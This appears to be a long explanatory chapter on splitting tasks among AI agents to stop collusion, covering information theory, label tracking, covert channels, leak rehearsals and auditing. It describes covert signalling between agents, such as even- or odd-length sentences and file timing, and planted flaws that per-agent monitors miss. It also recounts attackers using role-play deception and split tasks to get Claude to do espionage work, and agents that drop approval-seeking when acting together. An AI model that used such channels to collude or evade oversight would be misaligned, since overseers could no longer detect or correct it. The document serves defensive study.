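Even a carefully written assignment contains clues. Information theory offers a measure of how much the clues are worth, called *mutual information*. Let S be a sensitive fact about the whole task and Xᵢ be everything that agent i sees. Then

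I(Xᵢ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Xᵢ)

H(S) is the agent's uncertainty about the fact before it sees its piece, and H(S | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much the piece reveals about the fact, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. With N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so a clue that halves the possibilities reveals one bit. The difference ranges from zero, when the piece reveals nothing about the fact, to H(S), when it reveals the fact completely.

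Suppose the payment company will release its new version on one of thirty working days over six weeks, and the checking agent considers every day equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Its assignment includes the week of the release, because the code has to be ready by then. That leaves five possible days and reduces the uncertainty to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The agent has learned about 2.6 bits from the assignment, and its chance of guessing the day has risen from 1 in 30 to 1 in 5.

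The result depends heavily on what the agent already knew. If it learned in training that companies like this one release on Tuesdays, it starts with six possible days, or about 2.6 bits of uncertainty. The same assignment still reveals 2.6 bits, which is now enough to identify the exact day. The company should therefore consider how much uncertainty remains as well as how much the piece reveals.

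Because mutual information is an average, it can also understate the danger of a rare but complete leak. Suppose the company never mentions the week, but in one project out of four someone carelessly leaves the exact date in a comment that the checking agent reads. The average leak is a quarter of 4.9 bits, or about 1.2 bits, which is less than half the leak from naming the week. Yet across all projects the agent has a 27.5% chance of naming the right day, compared with 20% when the assignment names the week. For a saboteur that needs only one correct guess, the chance of guessing right is the better measure.

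A company can't calculate these figures exactly because it doesn't know what a model learned in training, but it can estimate them roughly by giving one piece to fresh copies of the model and counting how often they guess the fact. Researchers use similar benchmarks to measure leaks between agents. Agents that each score low may still know a lot as a group. In the cryptographic technique of secret sharing, for example, shares that reveal nothing individually reveal the whole secret when enough of them are combined.

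### Who puts the results together

Whoever combines the finished pieces usually sees most of the task. Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of team, which differed in how they did this. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. The last column shows how often agents failed to use something that they or their teammates had already established.

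| Layout | Tasks solved | Average turns | Missed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 24.1% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 8.3% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 11.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | not given |

Agents in the independent layout were the most isolated and solved the fewest tasks. Decentralised teams solved the most, but they relied on agents talking freely, which an operator that fears collusion can't allow. The centralised layout is therefore the natural choice for splitting information as a safety measure. In these tests it did about as well as a single agent but used nearly four times as many turns.

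Its coordinator holds the same position of trust as the decomposer and also sees everything that comes back. The payment company could give the two jobs to different people, and the second might notice a hole the first had left, but two people would then know all three facts. The company could instead have a conventional program, which can't conspire, assemble the pieces and test the result, though it would catch only the faults someone had thought to test for.

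Teams of agents look less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the single agent solved 52.2%, and the teams solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each combination of model and layout attempted only 20 of these repairs, so the small differences may be chance. The study's strongest models were of GPT-5's generation, and newer ones solve far more tasks alone. An operator that splits a task today will probably lose some performance, though the same split might have improved it a few years ago.

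### Signs of a bad cut

An agent that keeps asking for more context may have too little information to do its job. Each answer seems reasonable, but together the answers can reveal the whole task to one agent. The payment company should keep a list of what it has told each agent and treat every answer as a change to the split. A hostile agent can ask the same questions as a confused one. To tell them apart, the company could give the same piece to a fresh agent, preferably one running a different model. If that agent asks the same questions, the task was probably cut in the wrong place.

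An agent that asks no questions doesn't necessarily have enough context. It may guess, finish its piece and report success. In HiddenBench, the weaker models tended to agree on an answer early and didn't ask what the others knew.

A bad cut can also produce pieces that pass their own checks but don't fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, but few became part of the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. All the games were bad, even those built with few conflicts. Their controls were baffling and their pace didn't suit human players.

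Some mismatches are dangerous. Suppose the exemptions agent records the limit for small refunds as 5,000, meaning pence, and the checking agent's code treats the number as pounds. Each piece passes its own tests, and refunds of up to £5,000 skip the fraud check. The company would find this fault only by testing the assembled product, and even then it couldn't easily tell whether two honest agents had misunderstood each other or two hostile ones had agreed on the mistake. If the engineer had written the unit into both assignments, an innocent misunderstanding would have been much less likely.

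Finally, an agent may be able to guess the whole task easily from its own piece. File and function names often provide clues. If the checking agent's code calls a function named "skip_small_refunds", the agent can guess that small refunds are exempt without seeing the exemptions list. A neutral name would hide the clue, but it would also make the code harder for honest engineers to maintain.

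## Keeping the agents' information apart

Once an operator has split the task among agents, it has to stop each agent from learning what the others know. It can tell the agents not to share information, or it can set up the software around them so that they can't.

### Instructions and enforcement

The payment company could tell each agent in its assignment to keep its work to itself. This takes almost no effort, but the instruction is only more text in the agent's context. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model itself applies such guidance, so text that reaches the agent later can override it. Keeping the release date in a folder that the checking agent's tools can't open doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to obey.

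*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) measured the difference for a related rule, that an agent must get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this rule to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and showed each of them 150 requests five times. Some requests were ordinary, some were openly dangerous, and some disguised a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. The models let the disguised commands through in 94.7% of attempts. This figure counts a request for confirmation as letting the command through, because the study assumes that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A company with a person answering would do better. The five answers to a request agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

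Jing then had a conventional program, rather than the model, decide which actions to allow. A planner proposes each action, the program checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the record. Each approval covers the exact file that will run and works only once, so an agent can't get a harmless file approved and then swap it for another. Of 117 disguised attacks, 98.3% succeeded without any checks and 30.8% succeeded with these checks. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits where a program can write, reduced the success rate to 7.7%. That last figure relies partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves, but runs in the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate.

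The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. Jing traced the refusals to certain folders where the rules allowed work but the sandbox blocked it. An operator that enforces a split in several places should expect mistakes like this.

The study is by a single researcher, Jing, who also created the benchmark, and it does not cover collusion. It does cite a warning that separation of duties breaks down when agents can approve one another's requests. A conventional program avoids this problem if it gives the approvals instead.

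### Fresh contexts and access rights

The simplest way to separate the agents' information in code is to start a new agent for each piece of work. If the company had one agent write the exemptions list and then the screening code in the same conversation, that agent would know both facts. A new agent starts without knowing either, though someone has to explain the job again.

The company then has to decide what each agent's tools can reach. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such permissions as a graph, G = (S, R). S contains everything that can supply information, such as users, files, databases and agents. R contains every pair (s₁, s₂) where s₁ may access or influence s₂. The payment company would include (checking agent, screening code) in R and leave out (checking agent, release calendar).

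Leaving out that pair is not enough if the checking agent can still learn the date indirectly. If the release agent can write to a shared notes file that the checking agent can read, the date can pass from the calendar to the checking agent in two permitted steps. The company should therefore trace everything an agent could learn through any number of steps. A short program could do this for three agents and a few dozen files.

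Where the software enforces access rights also matters. In all four agent programs that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so anything that took over the agent could also take over its access controls. Jing's system kept the rules and the record where the agent could not write to them.

### Labels that follow the data

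Access rights determine who can open a file, but they don't control what happens to its contents afterwards. *Information-flow control* deals with this by attaching a label to the data and passing the label on to everything made from it. Suppose the company labels its calendar "release only". When the release agent reads the calendar, its context takes on the label, and so does every message it writes from then on. Before delivering a message m to a recipient r, a conventional program checks that

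L(m) ⊆ A(r)

where L(m) is the set of labels on everything the sender had read, and A(r) is the set of labels the recipient may see. The program doesn't have to understand the message, so rephrasing the date won't get it through.

The drawback is that labels spread. Once the release agent has read the calendar, even its note that a file is missing carries the calendar's label, so the checking agent can't receive it. Somebody has to be able to remove labels from harmless messages, and removing the wrong one leaks the secret.

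The strictest aim of information-flow control is *noninterference*, which means that what the recipient sees doesn't depend on the secret at all. If S is the secret and Y is everything the recipient sees, then

P(Y | S = s) = P(Y | S = s′)

for every pair of values s and s′. This is the same as saying that the mutual information between Y and S is zero. The payment company can't achieve it completely for the release date, because the other agents need deadlines and the deadlines depend on the date.

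*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes a system called FIDES that tracks labels in this way. FIDES blocked every violation on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents' tools return malicious text, and it caused fewer tasks to fail than simpler label tracking did.

Their own filter reads messages instead of tracking labels. It looks for protected facts, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes those it may not. Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures in their test went through. The filter reduced this to 29.25%, close to the 28.3% from removing every sensitive item for every recipient. But it preserved 94.1% of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 20.5% under blanket removal. The filter had failed to recognise 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that still went through. Filters that work by reading will always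 have this weakness, and colluding agents would have a strong reason to make their messages hard to recognise.

### Limiting the size of messages

An operator can also limit how much information passes between compartments. In *Twin Agent*, one agent reads untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts. The reading agent sees everything the acting agent has done so far, so a hint needs to contain only what the acting agent lacks for its next step. The software cuts short or blocks hints that are too long, and a detector blocks those that look like an attack.

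The researchers tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 232 real software bugs. They hid an instruction in each bug report telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. Hints could be up to 100 characters long.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents, no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two agents, short hints | 62.5% | 0.0% |

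Complete separation made the system useless because the agent repairing the bug had no information about what was wrong. Letting the agents share a hundred characters at a time was enough to restore the system's performance.

The researchers then tried a stronger attack. They searched for the most persuasive short hints and made the reading agent copy them word for word. This succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs (4.7%), but none of the successes recurred when they ran each case five more times. Longer hints generally made the system both more useful and easier to attack.

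On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful attacks fell from 41.5% to 0.1% and overall usefulness barely changed. But the success rate on tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. In the software tests, the design cost about twice as much to run as a single agent, and it has no formal guarantee.

A limit this loose would do little to prevent collusion. A hint of a hundred characters, each a letter or a space, can carry up to 100 × log₂ 27, or about 475 bits. That is almost a hundred times the 4.9 bits needed to convey the release date in the payment example.

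A menu of fixed messages lets much less information through. If the release agent can send only "ready", "not ready", "blocked" or "failed", each message carries at most two bits. Three messages can still carry up to six bits, which is enough for the date, so the company has to limit the number of messages as well as their size. The same applies to the lookup that tells the checking agent whether a payment is exempt. Each answer is only a yes or no, but an agent that asks about all ten kinds of payment will have the whole list. The company could prevent this by letting the agent test its code against an invented list.

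### Channels that designers overlook

The company deliberately set up the routes described so far. Agents on the same project usually also share things that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

*Shared storage* is the most obvious way for information to leak between agents. Temporary folders, test logs and the history of a code repository may be open to every agent. Even a file that an agent can't read can pass on information through its name, its size or the time it appeared.

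A *package cache* keeps copies of software libraries so that agents don't have to download them again. If agents can add to the cache, one can leave something there for another to find, as happened with a shared package store in the attack on Hugging Face. Even if agents can only request packages, the cache may reveal which ones others have already requested.

An agent's *memory* can undo the benefit of a fresh context. Siu and colleagues describe it as a store that persists across tasks and sessions and holds things like user preferences and conversation summaries. If the exemptions agent saves a note about small refunds and the company later starts the checking agent from the same user account, the checking agent may load that note before it reads its assignment.

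*Summaries* cause a similar problem within a single job. When a context grows too long, the agent's software may replace the older part with a summary, and an operator may use summaries to hand work from one agent to the next. A summary of the release agent's work is likely to mention the date because the date was important. If the software treats the summary as new text, the summary also loses any labels on the original.

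The wording of ordinary output is the hardest to control, because an agent can send another agent a hidden message by choosing between sentences that mean the same thing to a reviewer. For example, a sentence with an even number of words could stand for 0 and one with an odd number for 1. Forms with fixed fields leave less room for this than free text, but code and documentation can't be written as forms.

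The company can give each agent its own storage, make the package cache read-only and hide its request history, turn off memory, and write each handover from the assignment instead of from a summary. These measures take some effort and duplicate some downloads. The company can't do much about information passed through wording without giving up the work it uses the agents to produce.

### Why channels are easier to narrow than to close

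Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program didn't leak it. He sorted leaks into three kinds. A program can write to storage that another program reads. It can hide information in something it is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill. And it can use a *covert channel*, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson thought the customer had to list and block every channel, and he doubted any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

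Covert channels are hard to remove because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, programs that share a computer have to wait for one another, and one program can learn something about another from how long it waits.

Suppose the release agent hands over one file a day, and the checking agent can see whether it arrived in the morning or the afternoon. That is one bit a day, so the release agent could pass on the date in five days. The company could add random delays, so that the checking agent misreads the signal a quarter of the time. Information theory gives the most that such a channel can carry:

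C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a misreading. With p = 0.25 this is about 0.19 bits a day, and passing on 4.9 bits reliably would take about 26 days. A cheap measure has made the channel five times slower.

To keep delivery times from carrying information, the company would have to deliver every file at the same hour, regardless of when the agent finished it. Lampson suggested a similar approach, in which the operating system makes a program's visible behaviour match a pattern the customer has chosen, slowing the program down if necessary. But finished work would then have to wait. The company would also have to standardise the size of each file, the order in which files arrive, and anything else the checking agent can observe. Each of these measures has a drawback, and the company can never be sure it has found every way information could leak.

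Narrowing a channel protects large secrets better than small ones. At 0.19 bits a day, leaking a large program's source code would take thousands of years, but leaking a date would take less than six working weeks. The facts in the payment example are all small, so the company can't rely on slow channels to protect them. It would do better to shorten the time an agent has to leak them. If the engineer draws the release day at random and tells the release agent only the evening before, the agent has one night to pass it on.

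### How much leaks when no agent is hostile

Agents also pass on private information simply because they are trying to be helpful. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,000 office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as booking a patient's follow-up appointment. Each task came with private facts, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. A coordinating agent worked on each task with one other agent. They ran the tasks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept 4,979 complete records, or traces. They counted a leak whenever a fact the task didn't need appeared.

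| Where they looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |

A single agent doing the same tasks leaked private information in 43.2% of its final outputs, so dividing the work reduced leaks in the final output while private information spread inside the system. In 2,076 runs, or 41.7%, private information leaked into the messages or the memory but not into the final output. This is a share of all runs, although the paper calls it the share of violations that an audit of outputs alone would miss. Such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked somewhere.

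Instructions had little effect on these internal leaks. In a smaller set of tasks, telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. In a separate trial of 120 tasks, a program that removed private facts from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share those facts.

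The models in the study are old by now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%, but all five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs. The leak rate also depends on the set-up, since only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages in a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks.

*AgentLeak* measures whether private data reaches the wrong place, which can happen without collusion. If the release agent mentions the date in a note to the checking agent because it seems useful, it has leaked the date, but the two agents haven't colluded. The leak still matters for collusion because it gives the checking agent information that the two would otherwise have to share in order to collude. A low leak rate is less informative about collusion, because agents that never leak by accident might still leak on purpose.

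### How the shape of the network affects leaks

El Yagoubi and colleagues used only one arrangement of agents, a pair. In October 2026 Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of the same tasks in six arrangements: the original pair, a coordinator with six workers, a two-level hierarchy of seven agents, and groups of four, seven and ten in which every agent could message every other. None of the added agents had permission to see the protected fact.

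The share of runs with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. The fact reached at least one added agent in 34.4% to 38.6% of runs with a coordinator and six workers, 43.1% to 47.8% in the fully connected groups, and 49.9% to 52.2% in the hierarchy. The original pair had no added agents, so its rate was 0%. The number of agents mattered less than the arrangement, since groups of four leaked about as often as groups of ten.

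The software connecting the agents made a much bigger difference. Across eight frameworks running the same tasks on the same model, the leak rate ranged from 43.4% with AutoGen to 0.3% with Google's framework. How a framework passes information along may explain part of such differences. In the hierarchy, AutoGen agents passed messages from one to the next, and the fact reached added agents in 34.0% of runs when at least one was a single step away, but only 2.8% when all were further off. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, and distance made no clear difference there (55.9% and 60.3%). An operator that wants separation should therefore be wary of frameworks built on a shared record, even if the planned communication links keep the agents apart.

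Two of the study's findings are useful for writing the agents' assignments. Agents disclosed the protected fact 25.9% of the time when someone asked them to confirm a detail, and less than 3% of the time in every other kind of turn. The payment company could have its agents send such questions to the engineer. The kind of fact also mattered. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded confidential strategy in 27.6% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%. A rule that small refunds skip the fraud check is closer to strategy than to an account number.

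Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for cases where two agents could together work out a fact neither had, and found none in 172,949 pairs. This is reassuring about accidental clues, but it doesn't cover the danger in the payment example, where each agent openly holds one fact and the harm comes from using all three together.

### Testing the separation with a planted fact

A leak generally leaves no sign, as *A Note on the Confinement Problem* warned, so an operator has to look for leaks. The operator can plant a marked fact in one compartment and count the places where it turns up.

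The payment company could rehearse the whole job 100 times with invented data. In each rehearsal, it would give the release agent a release date drawn at random from thirty working days, along with a random code that appears nowhere else. Searching for the code is easy but will miss most leaks. In *AgentLeak*, searching for exact markers caught only 8% of leaks, while 82% were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code. The company therefore also needs a model, preferably from a different developer, to look for paraphrases of the date, such as "the day after the bank holiday".

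After each rehearsal, the company searches for that rehearsal's date in everything outside the release compartment: messages, tool calls, shared files, caches, memory, summaries and final outputs. It records the channel of each appearance and which agents could have read it. It should also have the model search each record for a date from a different rehearsal. Any matches are false alarms, and the company can use their number to judge how reliable the other results are. The main judging model in *AgentLeak* wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, a rate that would produce hundreds of false alarms in a long project.

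Finding nothing may only mean that the search doesn't work, so the company should hide the date in a few messages itself and check that the search finds it. The logs may also be incomplete. In Jing's system, 31.3% of records were lost without warning when eight programs wrote to the log at once, until Jing added a lock that made them take turns. Even if a perfect search finds the fact in none of n rehearsals, the true leak rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 3% after 100 rehearsals.

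The company should also ask the checking agent to guess the release date at the end of each rehearsal. Because the company drew the dates at random, an agent without any clues will be right about 3 times in 100, whatever it learned in training. If it is right 12 times in 100, information is getting through, even if the search found nothing. Deadlines are one likely source, and the company can check by repeating the rehearsals without them.

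These rehearsals measure what agents pass on by accident. For a harder test, the company can tell the release agent to communicate the date and the checking agent to watch for it, then compare the number of correct guesses with the number from the ordinary rehearsals.

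## What an auditor loses when information is split

If the rehearsals go well, the checking agent's record contains no trace of the release date, as the company intended. But a reviewer who reads only that record can't learn the date either, and so can't tell whether the agent's work fits into a plan that depends on the date.

### The assembled group state

For n agents, the assembled group state is

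G = (X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, M)

where Xᵢ is everything agent i has in its context, the tools it can use and everything it has done, and M is everything that has passed between the agents through any channel. Most of M also appears in the agents' own records, since a message leaves a copy with its sender and its recipient. M has a separate place because agents can communicate in ways that no log shows as a message, such as the hour at which a file arrives.

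Per-agent inspection tests each Xᵢ and combines only the verdicts, for example by raising an alarm if any agent fails. A group-level audit tests G. The two give the same result for some harms. If the release agent deletes the old version of the software, its own record shows the deletion. Other harms depend on how the records relate to each other. When the exemptions agent gave the refund limit in pence and the checking agent's code read it as pounds, neither record was wrong by itself, and an inspector could see the mismatch only by comparing them.

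### Two random bits

The smallest case has two agents. Each holds a random bit, 0 or 1, as if from the toss of a fair coin, and the agents will plant a flaw if their bits match. (The rule itself would look suspicious in a log, but the agents could have picked it up in training, and then their records need not mention it.)

| First agent's bit | Second agent's bit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Flaw |
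| 0 | 1 | No flaw |
| 1 | 0 | No flaw |
| 1 | 1 | Flaw |

Before reading anything, an inspector should put the chance of a flaw at 50%. Suppose the first agent's record contains a 0. That leaves the top two rows, one with a flaw and one without, so the chance is still 50%. A 1 would leave it at 50% too, and so would either value in the second agent's record. If P is the plan, then in terms of mutual information, the measure of how much a piece gives away,

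I(X₁; P) = 0, I(X₂; P) = 0, I(X₁, X₂; P) = 1 bit

The inspector can find the answer by combining the two records, but not from either one alone. A single record contains no information about the answer, so a cleverer inspector would do no better with just one. Reading both doesn't help if the inspector reaches a separate verdict on each, because both verdicts would be 50% and the answer would still be unknown.

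Real records are rarely this uninformative. Suppose the first agent's bit is 1 nine times out of ten, and the inspector knows this. A 1 in the second agent's record then makes a flaw 90% likely. Inspectors can use regular patterns to fill in what a record leaves out, but saboteurs can also use them to guess what they haven't been told. If the company picks its release day at random, as it should to frustrate saboteurs, its reviewer can't rely on a pattern either.

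### Plans in three or more pieces

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, extended the idea to any number of pieces as a way to protect cryptographic keys. Keeping only one copy of a key makes it easy to lose, but making more copies makes it easier to steal. His method divides the key into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while someone with only k − 1 pieces still finds every possible value of the key equally likely.

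The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose the release is on day 17 of 30, and someone wants to divide this number among three agents so that all three pieces are necessary. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 31. The person chooses two random numbers, say 6 and 2, and uses them to draw a parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret:

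q(x) = 17 + 6x + 2x² (mod 31)

The three agents receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 25, 6 and 22. Anyone with all three can work backwards:

q(0) = 3 × 25 − 3 × 6 + 22 = 79, which leaves 17 after division by 31

Someone who has only the pieces 25 and 6 can calculate only 57 plus an unknown number. Each of the thirty days corresponds to exactly one possible value of the missing piece, so no day is more likely than before.

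Shamir designed his secret-sharing scheme to protect against thieves, but the mathematics applies to anyone who holds too few pieces, including an auditor. If a plan takes three pieces to reconstruct, an auditor who compares agents' records two at a time could check every pair and learn nothing about it.

Splitting evidence this perfectly takes deliberate work by someone who starts with the whole secret. The payment agents' records are more revealing because each one openly contains one of the three facts. But the reviewer can read any of these facts in full and still not know whether anyone is using them together.

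### Distributed knowledge

In computer science, a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact (Halpern and Moses, 1990, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*). For example, if one agent knows that the release is on a Tuesday and another knows that nobody watches the payment alarms on Tuesdays, the group has distributed knowledge that nobody will be watching the alarms during the release, even though neither agent knows this.

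*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Epistemic Logic*, gives an example with two mothers, Alice and Betty. Each has a daughter who is at either the playground or the library, and each girl has promised to phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. If neither girl phones, Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can conclude that if her daughter is there, so is Alice's. Together they can work out that the girls are in the same place, which neither could have known alone. This is the two-bit case again, except that the evidence is two phone calls that were never made, so an auditor who collects only what agents did would miss it.

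Halpern and Moses place distributed knowledge at the bottom of a hierarchy. The next levels up are facts that someone in the group knows and then facts that everyone knows. The top level is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If computers share one memory and know only what is in it, the levels collapse into one, because anything that one computer knows they all know. An inspector could then see everything by examining any one of them. The levels separate again when each agent has its own compartment.

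Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for turning distributed knowledge of a fact into knowledge that somebody has. Their example is deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever. One program holds a file and waits for a printer, while another holds the printer and waits for the file. Each has information only about its own wait, so a separate procedure has to gather information from both to find the deadlock.

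An auditor looking for a scattered plan has to piece together the split information, and so do agents that want to collude. The auditor has an advantage, because only one reader has to see the pattern, while colluders who each have a separate part usually have to inform several agents and may leave traces when they do. This advantage disappears when the harm is accidental, because the agents don't have to inform each other to cause it. For example, the mismatch between pence and pounds let large refunds through without any agent needing to know about it.

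The definition also assumes that the auditor draws every conclusion the combined facts support, which real auditors don't do. Hu and Wang (2026) conclude in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that a monitor that checks pieces separately can't detect harm that leaves no sign in any one piece. They also conclude that seeing all the pieces helps only if the monitor can tell what they add up to.

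### Why the loss comes from inspecting separately

What a compartment hides from its agent it also hides from anyone who inspects only that agent. If S is a sensitive fact and A is any conclusion that an inspector draws from agent i's record alone, then

I(A; S) ≤ I(Xᵢ; S)

since nobody can get more information out of a record than it contains. The right-hand side is the quantity that an operator tries to bring close to zero when it cuts the task. The better it succeeds, the less a separate inspection can discover about S.

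The formula assumes that the inspector has no other source of information about S. The company's engineer already knows all three facts and may recognise a suspicious comment that would mean nothing to an outsider. An inspector who remembers one record while reading the next also joins the two. Some misconduct is obvious without context. If the checking agent writes that it is hiding a flaw, the reviewer can tell something is wrong without knowing the release date.

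The comment, the exemptions list and the timetable all still exist after the task is split, and an auditor who reads them together has at least as much evidence as one who reads the log of a single agent that did the whole task. An auditor loses information by inspecting the agents separately, and can recover it by joining their records, but this takes a lot of work and is not always possible.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

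The hacking group GTG-1002 used this kind of split against the people responsible for stopping it, by having Claude give other Claude agents harmless-looking pieces of its attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

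The agents that did the work lacked the context to refuse it. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed for a similar reason. A monitor that sees a routine technical request without the rest of the campaign lacks the context to flag it.

Anthropic itself gives more weight to deception. The attackers claimed to work for genuine security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping to test defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The same lie might have worked on a single agent that saw the whole operation, so the case doesn't show how much the split helped the attackers succeed.

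Anthropic, in the auditor's position, had to reconstruct the whole attack, but the attackers could see it from the start. Their software kept track of it and combined the results, and Claude wrote up its progress so that one operator could take over from another.

The campaign was eventually detected because its activity was sustained. At its peak it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. No single request would have revealed this pattern, but a monitor looking at the requests together could notice it without understanding what the tasks were for. The pattern is an unreliable sign of an attack, because legitimate projects also make many requests and a patient attacker could make fewer. Anthropic can also see only how people use Claude. If the attackers had spread the work over several developers' models, each developer would have seen less of it.

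### Safe agents in an unsafe group

An auditor who joins the agents' records can recover only the evidence those records contain. Some bad behaviour appears only when agents act together, so an operator that tests each agent alone will not have recorded it. Anderson points out that the safety documents developers publish with new models contain hardly any tests of several agents together. He argues that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has.

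Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show how this can happen with *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, ask a person for approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to ask, because the person will probably stop it if the action is harmful. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to act. If the agent expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, it asks whenever

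|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent asks as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget between them, 40% to the first agent's campaign and 60% to the second's. The first agent expects the following profits:

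| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without the other campaign, the first agent does best by asking (0.49 against 0.48), so a test of this agent alone would find it corrigible. The second agent passes the same test. But when the second agent launches, the first does better by launching too. If it asked, the manager might decide to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

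The failure depends on how the two actions combine. If the profits had added up, the other agent's campaign would have contributed the same amount whatever the first agent chose. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together. They call this result "knife-edge" because small departures from adding up can undo it. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would normally ask. If acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 once it believes the other agent will act. That is over the limit, so it stops asking.

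The advertising example is close to the limit, since the agents' 0.48 is barely below 0.5 and asking beats launching by only 0.01. A preprint of the same paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with wider margins, in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, and acting is best if the other acts, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In both theoretical examples, the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. The paper includes no experiments with real models.

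Agents in separate compartments are in a fairly similar position, because they often have to guess what the others will do. If the payment company tests each agent alone and finds that it waits for the engineer's approval, the company still doesn't know whether all three will wait when they work together. Combining the three sets of results wouldn't answer that question, so the company would have to run the agents as a group.

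### What joining the records costs

Before an auditor can join the records, someone has to collect them all. If ten agents each keep a record, and each record independently has a 5% chance of being incomplete, the chance that all ten are complete is about 60%. Ordinary maintenance can also destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face case, according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared away the agents' first message board without noticing what it was.

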